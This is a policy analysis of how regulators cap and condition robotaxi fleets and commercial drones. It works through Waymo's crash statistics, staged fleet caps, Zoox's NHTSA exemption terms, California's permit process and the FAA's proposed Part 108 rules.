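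| Fleet, at 50,000 miles per vehicle a year | 275 million miles (deaths no higher than human rate) | 161 million miles (injuries 20 percent lower) |
|---|---|---|
| 105 vehicles | 52 years | 31 years |
| 800 vehicles | 6.9 years | 4 years |
| 2,500 built each year | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |

A low injury rate suggests a low death rate but does not prove one. Suppose a fleet's injury rate and its death rate from ordinary crashes are both 80 percent lower than those of human drivers, but the fleet also has a rare fault that kills one person every 50 million miles. That fault adds two deaths per 100 million miles, which brings the fleet's death rate to twice the human rate. Its injury rate is still about 77 percent below the human rate.

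Human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death, but the ratio may differ for driverless cars because they crash in different ways. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports of driverless crashes with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. Two types of crash made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes than of the human ones. The share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for single-vehicle crashes and 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which a car turns across another's path, depending on how a reportable crash was defined. A language model sorted the crashes by type and was right about three-quarters of the time, though Jang's checks suggest that its errors do not explain the single-vehicle result.

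### Waymo's record against human drivers

Unlike most robotaxi companies, Waymo publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. Its safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
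| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |

The human rates come from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

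The result for serious injuries is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A single city may have too few to draw a conclusion. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its page lists as a 100 percent reduction. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their rate is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the local human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would also have had no serious-injury crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time.

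The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose injury figures came up in the Washington debate, compared police-reportable crashes by Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo drove only 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance.

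IIHS judged that 22 percent of the 736 robotaxi crashes would normally lead to a police report, according to Carrier Management (2026). Jang applied a similar standard and got 27 percent. If Waymo's count of these crashes rose in proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68 to about 61 percent. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the weaker result in San Francisco.

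A third comparison uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers and bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower. The figures were 86 and 90 percent compared with human drivers of recent car models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

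Critics have found weaknesses in these comparisons. Streetsblog USA considers the average human driver far too low a bar, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober drivers. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Another problem is that Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with no passengers, so there were fewer people to hurt. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28 percent injured someone, compared with 66 percent of human crashes. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deployed airbags fell by as much as injury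 crashes. This is a good answer on crash rates, but empty seats may still explain part of the fall in injuries.

Waymo claims more in its publicity than on its methods page. In a post on 24 September 2026, it called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The 841 is the gap between Waymo's injury crashes and the number expected from its benchmark, so it would change with the benchmark. On the methods page, Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths and that its analysis leaves out freeways. The evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries on city streets is strong, but it does not apply to other companies' software.

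### Widening a cap in stages

A regulator does not have to choose the final cap at the start. In sequential testing, the results of each stage determine the size of the next. One simple rule limits the harm that the next stage could do if the true rate is as high as the evidence allows:

miles allowed in the next stage = most harm the regulator will accept ÷ upper bound on the rate

Suppose the regulator will accept at most nine serious-injury crashes in any later stage, and starts with 20 vehicles for a year. If there are no such crashes, the caps grow like this:

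| Year | Vehicles allowed | Miles that year | Total miles | Upper bound, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 million | 1 million | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 3 million | 4 million | 0.75 |
| 3 | 240 | 12 million | 16 million | 0.19 |
| 4 | 960 | 48 million | 64 million | 0.05 |

After the third year, the upper bound is below the human rate of 0.21 in Waymo's benchmark. If one serious crash happens in the first two years, the bound at the end of the second year is 1.19 instead of 0.75, and the third-year cap is 152 vehicles instead of 240. With ten crashes, the third-year cap would be 42 vehicles, lower than the second-year cap. The rule can therefore raise or lower the cap, and the company can calculate in advance what cap each number of crashes would produce.

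Repeated reviews give a dangerous fleet more chances to look safe by luck. If each of four independent reviews had a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 19 percent. Reviews of an accumulating record overlap, so the real figure is between 5 and 19 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the regulator can allow each review a quarter of that risk. The bound for a clean record then becomes about 4.4/n, and the second-year cap falls from 60 vehicles to 41.

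The regulator should also fix the review dates beforehand. Otherwise a company could ask for a review whenever its record happened to look good. Kalra and Paddock recommend something broadly similar, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as knowledge grows.

### The cost of a cap that is too low

RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) makes the case against waiting for perfect vehicles in its title. As Waymo describes it, a later RAND modelling study by Kalra and Groves found that releasing vehicles that crash only slightly less than people do could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

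Waymo benefits from that conclusion, but a rough calculation supports it. About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025. If vehicles that were 10 percent safer had driven a tenth of the miles, about 370 fewer people would have died. At that rate, a five-year wait would mean more than 1,800 additional deaths.

This assumes that the vehicles are safer at release. If they are 10 percent more dangerous, about 370 more people die each year. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming a 10 percent improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so nobody could know beforehand whether the vehicles were safer or more dangerous.

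The argument also depends on robotaxi trips replacing car trips. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home adds miles to the road. These extra miles are a minor problem if the fleet is very safe. With 80 percent fewer crashes per mile, robotaxis could drive almost five miles for every human mile they replaced before total crashes rose, but with 10 percent fewer, they could drive only about 1.1 miles. A shocking early crash could also turn the public against the technology and delay safer versions.

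The harm a cap does depends on how long it stays in place after good evidence arrives. Suppose a company wants to run 10,000 vehicles and a cap holds it to 2,500, which removes 375 million miles a year. If the vehicles match Waymo's injury record, the cap leads to about 1,160 additional injury crashes a year. If they injure people at twice the human rate, it prevents about 1,410. The regulator could soon tell which is true, because the 2,500 vehicles would have about 7 injury crashes in the first month if they match Waymo and about 79 at twice the human rate. Starting with a low cap therefore does little harm, provided the regulator raises it when the results are good.

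### When counting fails

Miles driven before a software update are useful evidence only if the new software drives in much the same way. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a fault in software that the company had used on public roads only since 23 April. On 20 June an empty Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that had no traffic cones, braked hard and stopped. Zoox filed the recall on 8 July. At 50,000 miles per vehicle a year, its 105 vehicles would have driven only about 1.1 million miles on that version by then.

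Waymo mostly pools its miles across software versions, because splitting them into smaller groups makes differences harder to detect, and relies on separate checks before each release. Even a large fleet of 2,500 vehicles running one version for three months would cover only about 31 million miles, which is enough to learn about injuries but far too few to learn about deaths. A regulator could ask for results by version and restart the count after any update that substantially changes how the vehicles drive.

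Identical vehicles can also fail in the same way. Zoox estimated that all 105 had the defect, so any of them might have made the same mistake in the same smoke. Miles driven in clear air don't test for this fault, so the regulator would do better to count encounters with smoke. After 30 encounters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still one in ten. If wildfire smoke covered a city, a fleet of 5,000 could fail in hundreds of places at once, and a low cap would limit the damage. Deliberate misuse also makes the calculation unreliable, since an attacker will look for the fault and trigger it repeatedly.

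The Zoox incident injured nobody, so it would not appear in a count of injuries, although a vehicle that gets in firefighters' way can do serious harm. Other harms go uncounted because nobody reports them. If only a fraction r of harms reaches the regulator, the bound for a clean record is 3/(r × n). Suppose 30,000 patients take a drug and the regulator receives no reports of liver failure. The bound is 1 in 10,000 if doctors report every case, but 1 in 1,000 if they report only one in ten.

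Robotaxi companies have to report even minor crashes, but they write the descriptions themselves. Jang found that when a company had recorded an airbag deployment in the form's data fields, its written account left the deployment out at least 18 percent of the time. Tow-aways, by contrast, make crashes look more severe than they were, because companies also tow lightly damaged robotaxis that cannot resume driving themselves. This is why federal reports list 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

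IIHS has complained about missing mileage data, which also limited its own study. IIHS identified 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles that were probably serious enough for a police report, but it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

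## Setting the area and conditions in which driverless taxis may run

The calculations so far treat all miles alike, but a driverless taxi that handles a wide, dry street well may fail on a flooded one. Regulators therefore limit where and when these vehicles drive, as well as how many there are. They start from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed the driving system for.

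### Writing an ODD and detecting its edge

Each company writes the ODD for its own system. The definition in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers environmental and time-of-day restrictions, and any features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. A simple ODD for a city taxi might contain these entries:

| Element | Example entry | How to check it |
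|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets, no freeways | Compare the vehicle's position with a stored map |
| Speed | Posted limits up to 35 mph | Look up the limit on the map |
| Time | 6 a.m. to midnight | Clock |
| Weather | No heavy rain, fog or ice | Sensors on the vehicle, and forecasts |
| Exclusions | Railway crossings, flooded roads, fire scenes | Map for crossings, sensors and alerts for floods and fires |

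Roads, speed limits and hours are easy to check, because the routing software can reject an unsuitable trip before the vehicle moves. Weather and temporary hazards are harder, since they can appear halfway through a trip. The sensors have to detect the change, and the software has to recognize that it puts the vehicle outside its operational design domain (ODD). If either fails, the vehicle keeps driving outside its ODD.

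The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain, and to describe what they will do if they end up outside it. A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat to take over, so it must reach a minimal risk condition, which California defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

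The software may start this manoeuvre itself, or a remote assistant may order it. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or new instructions but, unlike a remote driver, does not steer or brake. The vehicle can keep going until it reaches a place where it can stop under control, and the manufacturer must explain how the vehicle will get clear of moving traffic where practicable.

The definition of a minimal risk condition covers only the risk of a crash. Where a taxi stops matters as much as whether it stops, because a taxi that halts across the exit of a fire station may block a fire engine even if it is in no danger of a collision.

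### Ability, permission and service

A map of where robotaxis run can show any of three areas:

- the ODD, where the company claims its system can drive
- the permitted area, where regulators let it drive
- the service area, where it currently picks up passengers

The areas a company requests, the areas named in its permission and the areas it serves can differ a lot. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox asked to run its vehicles in Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, and eventually in Austin and Miami. NHTSA's permission set speed limits for Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County only. A year later, The Straits Times reported that Zoox was carrying passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

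The public sees the area a company currently serves, but that area is a poor guide to future risk. A company that serves one neighbourhood under a county-wide permit can expand to the rest of the county without further approval. A regulator should therefore judge the permitted area as if the company already served all of it.

The ODD can also be wrong, because it records the conditions the engineers designed the system to handle, and the system may still fail in some of them.

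### NHTSA's letter to Zoox

Before Zoox got its commercial exemption, it ran its robotaxis as a demonstration. NHTSA has a separate legal power to exempt vehicles for research and demonstrations, which it had previously used for imported vehicles and on a small scale. From 2016 through 2024 it exempted 347 automated vehicles for 295 projects, little more than one vehicle each. On 4 August 2025, NHTSA (2025) gave Zoox permission to carry members of the public in vehicles without a steering wheel, subject to 28 conditions. These are the main ones:

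| Condition | What it protects against | What NHTSA can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Named routes and areas, on roads posted at up to 40 mph in Foster City, 25 in San Francisco and 45 in Clark County | High-speed crashes, and roads that NHTSA has not reviewed | How the vehicles perform in three known places |
| No driving in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, in winds above 25 mph, or on flooded or icy roads | Poor grip and poor visibility | Almost nothing about bad weather |
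| No revenue from fares | Pressure to expand for income | How riders use the service, though not what they would pay for |
| At most 50 vehicles at once to begin with | A fault that affects every vehicle | A month of results before the fleet grows |
| A trained remote assistant on duty at all times | A vehicle that continues into danger or cannot proceed | How often the software needs help |
| Notice of crashes and injuries within one business day, and of other risky events within five | The same fault causing harm again | What happened, while the evidence is fresh |
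| Monthly mileage for every vehicle | Unnoticed growth in exposure | The mileage needed to calculate rates |
| Expiry after one year | A temporary permission that nobody reviews | Whether a year's record justifies another |

The permission applied only to vehicles on an attached list. Zoox had to make a separate request for any others, even of the same model, so the list also capped the size of the fleet.

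To run more than 50 vehicles at once, Zoox had to submit a report on one full month of driving, provide metrics for August, and meet NHTSA and reasonably consider its feedback. The published text sets no performance threshold, although NHTSA blacked out part of the line about metrics. A bad month would apparently have met the condition as long as Zoox reported it. To act on those results, NHTSA would have had to use its general power to modify, suspend or revoke the permission.

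A month with 50 vehicles also provides little evidence about injuries. At 50,000 miles per vehicle a year, the fleet would drive about 208,000 miles. By the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers would average 0.8 injury crashes over that distance, and almost half the time they would have none.

NHTSA therefore also asked Zoox to report events that happen more often. Zoox's monthly report had to list every unplanned disengagement (when the driving system switches off unexpectedly), every unplanned human input, every attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, and every loss of connection for more than 15 seconds. It also had to list acceleration or braking above 0.5 g, or a lower threshold if the vehicle's limits required one. Braking at 0.5 g stops a car from 25 mph in about 2.3 seconds. If such events happened once every 1,000 miles, there would be about 200 in the first month, enough to compare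 cities or weeks. Each entry had to include the location, weather, speed and software version, so NHTSA could check whether an update had made things worse.

Other events, most of which do not appear in crash counts, required quicker notice. They included a traffic citation, an unexpected lane departure, and a vehicle that stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes because it could not proceed without outside help.

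Because the weather condition rules out driving in heavy rain, a year of operation may justify another year on the same terms, but it does not justify allowing heavy rain. For that, Zoox would need evidence from closed tracks, simulation or separately approved tests. Some of the wording is also hard to enforce. Anyone with a wind gauge can check the 25 mph limit, but NHTSA gave no measurement for "heavy" fog or "very wet" roads, so Zoox had to decide what counted as either.

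Zoox could install new software that had at least the same level of driving functionality. It needed NHTSA's permission to change the routes, the operating conditions or the vehicle's capabilities, and NHTSA asked for at least 45 days to respond. A vehicle could briefly leave its route or operating conditions if it had to react safely to a sudden emergency. Without that exception, a vehicle might have to stop in front of a danger it could have driven around.

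The ban on driving in heavy smoke did not prevent the fire-scene incident that led to Zoox's 2026 recall, because the software failed to detect the smoke. A remote assistant helped the vehicle to reverse, and firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. The reporting duty did make NHTSA aware of the incident. Zoox says it notified the agency five days later, under the terms of its exemption programme, and had new software on every affected vehicle 25 days after the incident.

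The permission expired on 4 August 2026, four days after the commercial exemption began. Within 15 days of expiry, Zoox would have had to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles or would keep them off public roads. This requirement is stricter than the terms of a Part 555 exemption, which lets vehicles stay in use.

### California's permit stages

In California, paid robotaxis need approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new DMV rules on 28 April 2026. A robotaxi company now goes through these stages:

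1. It tests with a safety driver for at least 50,000 miles.
2. It tests without a driver for at least another 50,000 miles. Members of the public may ride if nobody pays.
3. It applies to the DMV for a deployment permit, describing its ODD and its safety case.
4. It applies to the CPUC for permission to charge fares, with a plan for passenger safety.

According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles of testing at each stage. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. A vehicle without manual controls also needs proof that it meets the federal standards or has an exemption, so Zoox's federal approval does not replace any of these stages.

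Fifty thousand miles of testing provides limited evidence of safety, because a system that injured people at ten times the human rate would still have about a one-in-seven chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. The miles are more useful for checking that the system has been tested on the local roads, since the company must drive them throughout the intended operational design domain. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the safety case. The DMV then decides whether it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the deployment rules set no maximum crash rate.

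A company that wants to widen its ODD must file a new application with an updated safety case and 25,000 miles of testing. This applies to a new area or type of road, different days or hours, the removal of a weather restriction, a new vehicle model, or an increase in maximum speed of more than 15 mph. A company with a permit for 30 mph could go to 45 mph without a new application if it kept to the same roads and conditions. If average speed rose in proportion, Nilsson's model would predict 2.25 times as many injury accidents and about five times as many fatal ones. The model was built for ordinary traffic, so these figures are only a rough guide, but an increase of that size deserves a review.

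The DMV also changed the data it collects. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described a draft that dropped the annual disengagement reports and asked for more frequent reports on system failures. Under the final rules, companies with deployed robotaxis report their mileage and every immobilised vehicle each quarter. These reports suit driverless taxis better than a disengagement count, because the taxis have no safety driver to take over and usually stop when they visibly fail.

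A California deployment permit has no expiry date. It lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it, whereas NHTSA could have ended Zoox's demonstration by letting its letter expire. The DMV can also cut a company's operating area, hours or fleet, which is less severe than the suspension it imposed on Cruise in 2023.

The CPUC's review comes after the DMV's. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for each of Waymo's expansions:

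| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 266 |

Waymo was responsible for 68 of the 266 days between the two approvals, because it did not file with the CPUC until late January. In May, CPUC staff asked for more information about how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. Until the second approval, Waymo could drive in the new areas under its DMV permit but could not add them to its paid driverless service.

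Waymo's passenger safety plan has to cover matters that the DMV's driving tests would miss, such as how a blind passenger finds the right car or how staff respond to a hostile person outside it. Splitting the decision between agencies gives each a manageable task, but it can leave objections that neither agency addresses, as San Diego's transit agency found.

The CPUC may change its part of the process. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September 2026, covers, among other things, how companies disclose their ODD and attest to changes in it. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commissioners approve it, and the earliest they could vote was 8 October.

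### States with fewer conditions

Most states that welcome automated vehicles regulate them less closely than California does. Carrier Atlas, a trucking site, describes California as more prescriptive than at least 26 other states. It also says many California companies tested heavy trucks in states such as Texas because California offered no clear legal route until 2026.

A state can require insurance and obedience to traffic law without approving where the taxis operate. The company then chooses its own area, which can in effect be anywhere in the state. It can change that area within days in response to demand or new evidence, without paying for a permit or waiting for approval. But the state gives up the chance to examine a new district before the vehicles arrive. If the company has overestimated what its system can do, the state will find out from crashes, police reports or a federal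 recall.

It is hard to tell from crash data how much California's extra conditions achieve. In the insurance institute's comparison, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was about as large in Phoenix, where Arizona's rules are less restrictive, as in Los Angeles. This suggests that a careful company can do well under light rules, though Waymo developed its system while also meeting California's requirements. The comparison cannot show how a careless company would do, and the permit stages are probably most useful against companies that would otherwise launch too early.

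### Failures inside approved areas

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). He said vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison told developers to focus on the problem immediately and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

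He also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases", and that failing to handle them is a functional insufficiency. A company therefore cannot solve the problem just by listing fire scenes as an exclusion in its ODD, since the vehicle must still recognise a fire scene in time to stay away.

The letter contains no counts or mileage, so readers can't calculate how often this happens or compare the rate with that of human drivers. It also names no company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests the details point to Waymo, but Waymo has the largest fleet and would probably have the most incidents even if its vehicles were better than average. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* promises the first major federal safety guidance for developers since 2017. Until that guidance and the planned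 driving standards exist, NHTSA relies mainly on investigations, recalls and the conditions attached to exemptions.

Since July 2026, California officials have been able to send a company an emergency geofencing message, which marks a temporary area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. It must also answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and have staff who can immobilise a vehicle or let an emergency worker move it.

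This should help at a long-running fire, but it will help less in the first minutes because somebody has to send the message first. The company then has two minutes to respond, and a taxi at 25 mph covers more than three-quarters of a mile in that time. The vehicle still needs to recognise flashing lights and cones by itself.

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children, but robotaxis have driven around stopped buses. Geofencing schools would not prevent this, because buses pick up children on ordinary streets all over a city. The regulator could ban robotaxis during the school run, but that would also remove them from the morning commute. Otherwise it has to test whether the vehicles stop for buses. The published conditions in the Zoox letter do not mention school buses, though Zoox had to obey all traffic laws and report citations.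 In California, police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for priority review.

Floods are easier to plan for, because a company can mark low underpasses on its map and withdraw its vehicles when forecasters expect heavy rain. But water can collect where nobody expected it, and robotaxis have come to a halt on flooded roads. Stopping is the right response before a vehicle enters deep water, but if its fallback procedure stops it too late, it may be stuck in the water with passengers inside.

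A power cut can affect a whole fleet at once. Traffic signals go dark across a district, and vehicles that rarely need help may all need it within the same few minutes. San Diego's transit agency cited the San Francisco outage of December 2025 when it warned that robotaxis could shut down and block streets or trolley tracks.

This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical fleet of 500 taxis with 20 remote assistants, where each request takes an assistant one minute. On a normal day, each taxi asks for help once every two hours, so about four assistants are busy at a time. During the power cut, each taxi needs help after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can still handle only 20 requests a minute, which is enough to keep about 100 taxis moving. The other 400 are stopped, most of them in a queue that takes about 19 minutes. With 100 taxis and the same staff, there is almost no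 queue, and only about 17 taxis are stopped at any moment.

The number of taxis an area can safely hold depends partly on how many people can help them during a disruption such as an outage. A regulator could test this by simulating an outage before it allows a larger fleet. Companies have no common standard for remote assistance. Senator Ed Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that companies' policies and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely, and asked the agency to investigate.

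### What a map can limit, and who bears the risk

Restricting taxis to a mapped area works well for hazards that stay in one place. The boundary can exclude freeways, railway crossings and districts where the company has not tested. It does not keep taxis away from temporary hazards inside the area, such as a fire or a stopped bus, or limit how many taxis operate there.

A smaller area can increase the risk for the people who live there. If 100 taxis drive five million miles a year across 50 square miles, each square mile gets an average of 100,000 miles of driving. If the regulator cuts the area to 10 square miles and the same 100 taxis drive as many miles, the average rises to 500,000. A regulator that shrinks an area should therefore also consider reducing the fleet.

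Before passengers boarded in the Zoox demonstration, Zoox had to tell them that the vehicle was operating under an exemption. It also had to put warnings inside and outside the vehicle. It could not carry children under 8, and other minors needed an adult with them. Pedestrians and other drivers got less information, which Zoox planned to provide through press releases, answers to common questions and community outreach. NHTSA withheld the appendix that described the routes because Zoox had claimed it as confidential business information, so residents could not check whether the routes included their street. The commercial exemption improves on this by requiring public maps.

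In California, a company must notify local authorities in writing of its ODD, the roads it will use, its start date and its hours, but the authorities have no veto. The San Diego transit agency argued in its protest against Waymo's expansion that cities and counties should have a say. It also feared disruption to its buses and trolleys, and harm to the taxi trade. CPUC staff rejected the protest because they could only consider whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules. They said that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility, and that local control belonged in the general rulemaking the CPUC had opened in August 2025 (CPUC, 2025).

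Each of those answers may be legally correct, but the DMV had approved the area two months before Waymo filed with the CPUC. The DMV's deployment rules give a manufacturer a hearing if the agency refuses or suspends its permit, while local authorities get written notice. A transit agency worried about blocked trolley tracks would need to be heard before the DMV decides.

There are good reasons not to give every city a veto. Waymo argued that local vetoes would create a patchwork of rules. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals supported its expansion, including groups for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, and many stressed access and fewer collisions. A city council could deny those benefits to people who live elsewhere and travel through. The state could instead give local agencies a right to a reasoned answer on matters they know well, such as trolley crossings and ambulance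 routes.

Residents also need to see what happens in their district. Robotaxi companies in California must report where each immobilised vehicle stopped, but the DMV requires only the total mileage for each vehicle. Without mileage by district, ten stopped taxis in one neighbourhood could mean that the software performs badly there or that the company drives there more. The CPUC collects its own data, which may supply the missing mileage for passenger trips. If the DMV also required mileage by district, it could find the districts where the vehicles perform badly and restrict driving there first.

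## Limiting where and how many drones may fly

A drone that fails in flight may fall on a bystander. The danger depends on how many drones fly over a place and how many people are below, and aviation regulators limit both. At first, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited the number of drones only indirectly, by requiring people to watch them.

### Part 107 and its waivers

The FAA's basic rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, date from 2016 and cover aircraft of up to 55 pounds. A drone may normally fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground and no faster than 100 mph. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, the pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in view for the whole flight. The original rules also banned most flights over people and at night. A 2021 amendment allowed some of each, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow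 drone operations beyond visual line of sight*.

Someone who can see a drone can steer it away from other aircraft and from people. The line-of-sight rule also ties the amount of flying to the number of staff. If an observer can follow a small drone for half a mile in each direction, a company needs 30 observers to inspect 30 miles of railway in one flight.

The company can apply for a waiver, which lifts a particular rule if the FAA finds that the flight would still be safe under the waiver's terms. The railway inspector might offer a ground radar that detects approaching aircraft, a route that stays close to the track, and an automatic landing if the radio link fails. By granting the waiver, the FAA would accept these safeguards in place of the observers.

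Waivers work well for unusual flights, but flights beyond the operator's sight are no longer unusual. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* cites a government audit's count of 26,870 approvals for such flights in 2023, and describes the approval process as slow and unpredictable.

### The proposed permit and certificate

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of standard rules for these flights, for uses including package delivery, agriculture and surveying (FAA, 2025). A company would no longer need someone to watch each drone, so the FAA proposed explicit limits because staff numbers would not limit the size of its fleet.

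DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives the general limits in the proposed rule. Drones would mostly stay below 400 feet, fly at no more than 87 knots (100 mph) and weigh no more than 1,320 pounds with their load. The FAA would sort the ground below into five categories by population density, from remote land in Category 1 to big-city downtowns in Category 5, with stricter requirements as density rises. It proposed to take the densities from LandScan USA, a population dataset from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Such a dataset shows where people usually are, so it could miss a temporary crowd, such as one at a street festival.

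A company would choose between two kinds of authorization:

- A permit covers lower-risk work in one of eight fields. Pillsbury, a law firm, gives the fleet limits as 100 drones for package delivery and 25 each for agriculture, surveying and civic work. Supply Chain Dive adds that delivery drones could weigh up to 55 pounds and fly over Category 3 areas, which include suburbs, but nothing denser.
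- A certificate covers larger or riskier operations. The company would need a safety management system (a standing procedure for finding and correcting hazards), a training programme and an assessment of the risk to people on the ground.

These numbers are still proposals. By law, the FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Before that deadline, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the White House office that reviews regulations still had the rule, which it received on 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the text was not public when the FAA submitted it. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming". His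 remark suggests few changes but does not confirm any particular figure.

### One delivery company on both routes

Suppose a company delivers parcels in the suburbs with 100 drones, each flying five hours a day. Under the FAA's proposed rules, it could apply for a permit. It would fly a model that the manufacturer had tested against industry standards, a process that the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes as faster than full aircraft certification. According to RotorHub's *FAA BVLOS drone operations proposed rules*, the company would also give the FAA the boundaries of its operating area, its landing and loading areas, and an approximate number of daily flights.

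The company then wants to operate 1,000 drones and serve downtown. Either change would require a certificate. To see why both changes matter, suppose each drone crashes out of control once every 10,000 hours and each crash hits anyone outdoors within a 10-square-metre area. There are 200 people outdoors per square kilometre in the suburbs and 2,000 downtown.

people hit per year = flight hours × crashes per hour × people outdoors per km² × area hit in km²

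| Operation | Authorization needed | Crashes a year | People hit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drones, suburbs | Permit | 18 | 0.04 |
| 100 drones, downtown | Certificate | 18 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 drones, suburbs | Certificate | 183 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 drones, downtown | Certificate | 183 | 3.7 |

Flying ten times as many drones over ten times as many people multiplies the expected harm by 100. To bring the harm back to the level under the permit, the company would have to cut its crash rate from one in 10,000 hours to one in a million. A safety management system and better training might achieve part of that, but the FAA would need evidence of the crash rate itself to know whether they had.

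DLA Piper describes the fleet limit as a cap on active aircraft, so a company's fleet cannot build up year after year as it can under the cap on exempted vehicles. But as with the capped shuttles in the earlier example, a company can still increase exposure by running each drone for more hours, and it has a reason to do so because a 101st drone would require a certificate. The limit also applies to each company separately, so five delivery firms could fly 500 drones over the same suburb. The FAA could detect this by using the boundaries and daily flight numbers that applicants submit to total the flights in each area.

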